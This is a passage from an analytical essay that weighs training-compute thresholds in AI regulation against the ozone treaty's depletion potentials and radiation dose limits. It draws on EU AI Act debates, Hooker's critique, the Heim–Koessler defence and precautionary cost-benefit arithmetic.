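One could still argue that AI regulators, like ozone scientists, need only the ratios between weights, because shared errors cancel. For example, the treaty's weights for CFC-12 and HCFC-22 are both too high, partly because scientists later raised their estimate of CFC-11's lifetime, but the ratio between them has changed much less. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone as about 18 tonnes of HCFC-22 by the treaty's weights, and about 20 by the 2022 estimates.

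For AI misuse, a simple model of the absolute risk would be:

Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If the first and last terms are the same for two models, they cancel, and the ratio of the models' risks equals the ratio of their chances of success.

Attackers can choose which model to use, so the number of attempts is unlikely to be equal across models. Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time with one model and 12 percent with another. If equal numbers use each, the second model leads to 1.2 times as much harm. But if 90 out of 100 attackers choose the second model, they succeed 10.8 times on average, while the 10 who use the first succeed once, so the second model leads to about eleven times as much harm. A tonne of CFC-12, by contrast, does not become less harmful when someone else releases a more destructive gas.

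Errors in the chance of success might not cancel either. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and testers estimate that one model completes each step 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. By these estimates, the better model is (0.6 / 0.5)^10, or about 6, times as likely to complete the attack. If the testers have overestimated both figures by 10 percentage points, the correct ratio is (0.5 / 0.4)^10, or about 9. The error would cancel only if it multiplied both success rates by the same factor.

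The two models would also need to pose the same kind of danger, have similar safeguards and face similar defences. These conditions are most likely to hold when one company trains two models at about the same time, with the same data and methods, and releases them to the same users. MIRI notes that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and both would be nearly fixed in this case. The model with more training compute would probably be more capable and more dangerous. That ranking is enough to decide which to test first, but a quota would also require knowing how much more dangerous it was.

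Researchers could measure such ratios directly by comparing novices who use a new model with novices who use an openly available one on the same laboratory tasks. The open model would be the reference, as CFC-11 is for ozone depletion. This would take much larger trials than the one with 153 novices. If about 5 percent of people succeeded with each model, estimating the ratio to within a factor of 1.5 would require roughly 900 people in each group.

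The resulting index would rate whole models, whereas an ODP applies to each tonne of a substance. If a model gave novices three times as much help as the reference in a trial, multiplying that result by the model's FLOP count would make no sense, because the result would already include the compute's contribution.

| Task | Would reliable danger ratios between models be enough? |
|---|---|
| Trading one model for another | Yes, for a single kind of harm |
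| Adding up models | Only if the harm from each did not depend on the others |
| Choosing a limit | No, since the reference model might itself be too dangerous |
| Checking success | No, since every risk could fall while the ratios stayed the same |
| Settling disputes | Yes for disputes about ratios, no for disputes about the limit |

### What a metric leaves out

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds "operationalize a theory of what risk is". Once a law sorts AI systems by compute, officials collect information about chips and data centres and pay less attention to who uses a system and for what. The companies that own the data centres also gain influence, because they control much of the evidence.

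Gupta and Reddie think a poorly defined harm also makes rules easy to abandon. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued rules that restricted exports of advanced chips and trained models, largely on the basis of compute. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind them, saying they burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials did not have to show that the danger had fallen, because nobody had specified which harm the controls were meant to prevent.

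That probably explains only part of the reversal. The United States has also twice given notice that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, although scientists understand very well how carbon dioxide warms the planet. A harm model can't stop a new government from reversing a policy, but it lets critics estimate the damage.

Ozone scientists have also had to choose between metrics. McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994) records a witness in a London libel trial explaining why a series of scientific reports had begun to use chlorine loading, which leaves out part of the chemistry. By 1990, researchers were less confident that they had identified all the reactions needed to calculate ODPs, so they used a measure of an earlier step in the causal chain, much as AI regulators count compute because they can't measure danger. But ozone scientists could keep studying the missing reactions and compare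 their calculations with measured ozone, and ODPs are now the standard again.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that every workable rule simplifies, as a speed limit does by ignoring the driver's skill and the condition of the brakes. The alternatives to compute also have serious problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers consider a model's design hard to quantify and have no standard way to measure the quality of its training data. Finke thinks that direct limits on capability would avoid the need for a proxy, but that nobody can yet define levels that developers couldn't game. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that risk thresholds are a more direct basis for decisions, but only once there are reliable ways to estimate risk.

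Simplification alone is no objection to a rule if people can find out how much the rule gets wrong. A car at 60 kilometres an hour has 44 percent more kinetic energy than at 50, and governments can compare deaths on roads with different speed limits. In the comparisons with later estimates, the ozone treaty's weights are off by a factor of about two at most. For training compute, researchers know roughly how large the error is when it is used to predict test scores, but nobody knows how large the error is in predicting harm. A regulator can still use a FLOP count to pick out unusually large training runs. But if a treaty used it to divide up an allowed amount of danger, governments could comply fully without knowing whether the danger had risen or fallen.

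## Regulating before the causal link is established

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before scientists had gathered much of the evidence now cited in its favour. Supporters of compute thresholds can therefore argue that governments have rightly acted on a conjecture before.

### What negotiators knew in September 1987

In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic and found about as much as industry had ever released, which meant that almost nothing near the ground was destroying it. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a prediction that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and the freed chlorine would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle. Within about two years, researchers using balloon-borne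 instruments had found that CFCs became scarcer with height much as predicted, and that the stratosphere contained chlorine monoxide.

It was much harder to say how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual global loss if CFC emissions stayed constant:

| Year of report | Estimated ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent, with a range of 2 to 20 |
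| 1979 | About 16 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

The estimate of ozone loss more than doubled in 1979, largely because chemists had found that a reaction between hydrogen and nitrogen compounds was far faster than they had thought. Later corrections to other reaction rates brought the estimate down by about four fifths from its 1979 level.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, and scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine, air circulation or the sun was responsible when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The models that governments used in the negotiations did not include the ozone hole. The aircraft flights that largely settled the cause were still under way on the day of the signing, and NASA released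 the first results two weeks later.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre writes that when the ozone negotiations began, it was uncertain whether the damage was real, how large it was and what it would cost to prevent. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that people derided and hotly debated the theory before scientists proved it (Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*).

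Scientists reached firmer conclusions only after the signing. In March 1988 the international Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was declining around the world. The panel attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine, but it did not reach a consensus on the cause of the global decline (Grundmann, 2018, *Ozone and climate governance*). DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, announced within days that it would stop making the gases. In June 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

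Grundmann uses this sequence to argue against the popular view that scientists first agreed and governments then followed. He gives more weight to economics. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. The United States had also banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, so American manufacturers wanted their European rivals to face similar rules. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont patented a process for making the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980.

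### How far the precedent supports AI rules

The ozone treaty is a good counterexample to the claim that governments should wait for proof. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) says the treaty began a global phase-out long before the science was certain. The 1987 text required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs, but that was still a substantial step, given that official forecasts of ozone loss had ranged from 2 to 16 percent within a decade.

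The precedent is weaker for rules based on training compute. Molina and Rowland's hypothesis specified the gases, the reactions and where in the atmosphere they would happen. If balloons had found CFCs passing through the upper stratosphere intact, the theory would have been wrong. The conjecture that models trained with enough compute will endanger very large numbers of people doesn't yet specify which dangerous ability will appear at which amount of compute, so it is hard to say what measurement would count against it.

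Researchers can test narrower claims. Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped novices with biology in a laboratory trial, which could have come out either way. A closer equivalent of the 1974 hypothesis would be a prediction that ten times the training compute will triple the share of novices who succeed. Researchers could check that prediction, but they have no theory from which to derive it.

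The negotiators of 1987 therefore had a harm model, though it was unconfirmed. They already had ODPs, and when better measurements arrived, it was clear which numbers they affected. Governments had also agreed to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science.

People can also easily overrate the precedent because the theory turned out to be correct. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would thin the ozone layer. The reaction rate that raised forecasts of ozone loss from CFCs in 1979 lowered them for the aircraft, and for a time some models predicted a slight increase in ozone. After later corrections, the models predicted a loss again. Scientists had a plausible mechanism but had been unsure whether its effect was harmful.

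Supporters of early AI rules can answer that a damaged ozone layer recovers over decades, so people could correct their mistakes, while an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. If they are right, waiting is more dangerous for AI than it was for CFCs. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that training compute is the right thing to limit.

### The case for a filter

Regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine without claiming that it measures danger. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most detailed defence of this approach. It calls compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but still considers it the best first screen available, mainly because regulators can get the number early and check it.

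Developers usually know how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company can predict its compute with high confidence by the time it commits its resources, up to two weeks before a large run. The European law requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

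Outsiders can check the figure by comparing two calculations. One is the 6ND formula, which uses the size of the model and its training data. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that they actually achieve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, training would have taken:

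3.8 × 10^25 / (16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days

An official can tell whether a declared total is plausible if the data centre discloses how many chips ran and for how long. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and a gap of more than a factor of ten would suggest a false report. This check is better at finding mistakes than fraud because the developer supplies most of the inputs.

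Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies. Heim and Koessler would let governments require some precautions above a compute threshold, provided that developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. They object to using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy in 2024. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advised against using compute thresholds alone and concluded that, if governments use them at all, the thresholds may work best as an initial filter.

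### Hooker's objection

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker doubts that a fixed compute threshold can do even this job. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so governments can't tell whether they have set the threshold too high or too low. None of the laws she examined included a justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She adds that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, already occur in models far below either threshold.

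One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms with only 8 billion. This is a real failure of size as a guide to capability, though it is less dramatic in operations than in parameters. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

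Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The larger model has about 22 times as many parameters but used about five times as much compute. Both were also below the European threshold, so the example provides little evidence about how well compute separates the leading models from the rest.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to a certain percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds. Yet both sides reject compute as the only criterion and expect thresholds to change. They disagree about whether a compute filter catches enough of the dangerous models to be worthwhile, and neither has the data to settle that.

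### False alarms and misses

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A regulator is choosing between two thresholds:

| Threshold | Models flagged | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |
| Higher | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

If compute were unrelated to danger, flagging 40 of the 200 models would catch only two of the dangerous ones on average. The lower threshold catches nine because compute and danger are strongly related in this example.

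The lower threshold's false alarms lead only to unnecessary testing, but that testing takes staff time. Suppose the regulator has the staff to evaluate only 20 models a year. With the higher threshold, it can examine all 12 flagged models, including six dangerous ones. With the lower threshold, if it picks 20 of the 40 flagged models at random, it will examine four or five dangerous ones on average. To benefit from the lower threshold, officials would need more staff or another way to decide which flagged models to examine first.

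The regulator would also have trouble finding out how many dangerous models it had missed. If it tested a random sample of 20 of the 160 models below the lower threshold and found none dangerous, there could still be about 20 dangerous models among the 160, because a sample of that size would miss all 20 about 6 percent of the time.

All these numbers hold only if evaluators recognise a dangerous model when they test it. A regulator can filter for the largest training runs without a harm model, but needs something like one to decide what to do with them.

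### The European threshold as a test case

EU lawmakers explained their choice of compute in the preamble to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Recital 111* says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that training compute was one of the relevant approximations for capability when the law took effect. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably chose the 10^25 threshold to capture models at least as capable as the best ones available during drafting. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, likewise says the purpose is to single out the most advanced models as the technology improves.

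The recital also sets a more demanding standard, under which thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Compute is a reasonable guide to which models are most capable at a given date, but there is no comparable evidence that it predicts systemic risk.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would require it to regulate far more companies and systems than it had planned for, because many companies could afford a training run of that size. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, Erben and colleagues forecast a cumulative total of 25 to 2,007 models above the threshold.

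There is no reliable public count of models above the regulatory threshold, partly because many developers don't publish their training compute. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that more than 30 models had crossed it by May 2026, but the figure is secondhand and the report rates the evidence as weak. A month earlier, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months.

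The threshold may also miss important models. In 2025 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that many models were probably above it, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute (Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*). Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but could exclude more models like DeepSeek's, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission can partly avoid this trade-off by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

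Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to work on systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, Bertuzzi reported, experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the number, but it had not committed to an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

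The dispute became more pressing on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand access to a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order a company to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. If a thorough evaluation took two person-years, the unit could complete at most 18 a year.

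### A rank instead of a dose

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year and suggested it could stay at a tenth of the largest known training run.

Suppose the largest run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the trend Erben and colleagues cite, it will reach about 10^28 operations after two years, and the threshold will rise to about 10^27. A model trained with 10^26 operations would start above the threshold and end up well below it, though its capabilities would not have changed.

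This makes the threshold a measure of rank. An equivalent ozone rule would cover only the ten most destructive gases on the market, and it would stop controlling CFC-12 if worse gases pushed it out of the top ten.

A moving threshold makes more sense for AI if its purpose is to learn about new dangers. New abilities probably appear first in the most advanced models, and by the time a model drops out of the top 20, regulators may have examined it and others may have built defences. But those defences may not arrive, and a model that anyone can download remains available after it drops out. A ranking also can't show whether all of the top 20 are safe or all are dangerous.

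### The comparison with radiation

Radiation regulators also rely on a link that nobody has measured well at the doses most people receive. Under the linear no-threshold model, each extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total:

Extra risk of fatal cancer ≈ 5 percent × dose in sieverts

The usual limit for public exposure from regulated sources is one millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) a year. By this formula, a single dose of that size adds a lifetime risk of about 1 in 20,000.

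The main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people since 1950, including residents who were not in the cities at the time, and estimated the survivors' doses from where they were during the bombings. The excess of cancers is clear above roughly 100 to 200 millisieverts. At lower doses, any excess is hard to distinguish from the cancers people get anyway.

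David Brenner and colleagues explained in 2003 that if radiation risk is proportional to dose, the number of people needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of the dose. A study that needs 500 people at 1,000 millisieverts would need 50,000 at 100 and about 5 million at 10.

The low-dose estimate is still in dispute. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued that the linear model probably overstates small risks because cells can repair some of the damage. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at fairly low levels. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear model.

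The link to harm is inferred for both radiation rules and compute thresholds, as a supporter of compute thresholds might point out, but the inference is much stronger for radiation. Zero extra dose adds no risk, and researchers have counted the cancers at high doses, so the argument is about the shape of the curve between two known points. With compute, people have observed only models that did not cause a catastrophe, and they are extrapolating from those to larger ones.

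The sievert also includes weights for different kinds of radiation. For the same energy absorbed by the body, alpha particles count 20 times as much as X-rays. Scientists chose that factor largely from experiments with cells and animals. In this respect, a sievert is more like an ODP-weighted tonne than a FLOP. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends the limits, still advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths.

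Current compute thresholds lack evidence of how training compute affects even one step toward harm. Researchers could gather such evidence by training a family of models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then testing how much each model helps novices with harmless laboratory work. The results would give AI rules a firmer basis, though they might not apply to other model families.

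### The precautionary argument

The argument for limiting compute now has five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | Many experts agree, but their probabilities differ enormously |
| People could not undo the damage | True of mass deaths, less clear for economic disruption |
| Proof would arrive too late | Plausible for the last steps, but researchers can test many early ones now |
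| Larger training runs raise the risk | Plausible for the largest runs at a given time, but nobody has measured by how much |
| The rule costs less than the harm it prevents | Depends heavily on the rule |

Simple arithmetic shows how much the cost of the rule matters. A rule is worth having if:

Reduction in yearly probability × loss from a catastrophe > yearly cost of the rule

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A ban on large training runs that costs $500 billion a year in lost benefits would have to lower it by 5 percentage points, which is impossible if the yearly risk is already below 5 percent. A government can therefore justify a reporting rule while knowing very little about how well it works, but it needs much better evidence to justify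 a ban.

Someone who worries about human extinction will object that $10 trillion is far too low. If the loss is a hundred times larger, the same ban needs to lower the yearly probability by only 1 in 2,000. If the loss is unlimited, any reduction is enough, and the same argument would justify ever stricter limits, up to a ban on all training.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of disaster, so a rule against taking such risks would forbid almost everything. Delaying AI might also delay a vaccine or a defence against cyberattacks. Counting the dangers of going without AI as well as those of building it changes the answer about whether to delay it.

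Some versions of the precautionary principle have limits. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures". That wording rules out unlimited sacrifice, but judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how much harm it would prevent. For limits on training compute, that is hard to estimate without a model linking compute to harm.

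The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested a different limit in 2006. He would put avoiding the worst outcome above all else only when people lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face an outcome they could not accept. AI probably meets the first condition. Many people would deny that it meets the second, and could point to the new medicines and mathematics that AI might produce.

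Governments had an obvious goal for CFCs, almost no production, because companies had found substitutes for most uses. Hardly anyone proposes to end all training of AI models, so an AI rule has to allow some. Heim and Koessler propose letting developers remove precautions that prove unnecessary, which would determine how far to restrict each model, if evaluators can agree on what counts as adequate evidence. This is a better use of precaution than a permanent, arbitrary cap because the initial restriction allows time for testing.

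### Other triggers

Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of trigger by when someone can measure them, how easily, and whether outsiders can check the result.

| Trigger | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer, such as staff or revenue | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Training cost or compute | Before training | Ignores how people use the model |
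| Results of capability or risk tests | After training | Depends on whether the tests are trustworthy |
| Impact, such as number of users | After release | Developers of downloadable models may not know it |

Capability tests measure something more closely related to harm than compute does, because they measure a model's abilities directly and avoid the uncertain inference from operations to abilities. A test of whether a model can break into a network is more informative about cyberattacks than any FLOP count. But such tests don't measure access, intent or defences, and they come too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. The number of users can indicate how widely a failure would spread, but a model that helps with biological weapons is dangerous even if it has only one determined user.

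Developer-based triggers are usually less closely related to harm. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a threshold based on staff numbers could miss leading AI companies, because they can be fairly small, and could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test identifies companies that can afford to comply, but a developer with less revenue could train an equally dangerous model.

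In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. Spending is no better than compute as a measure of danger, but rules that apply to the whole company could cover how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. These practices can matter as much as the size of any one training run.
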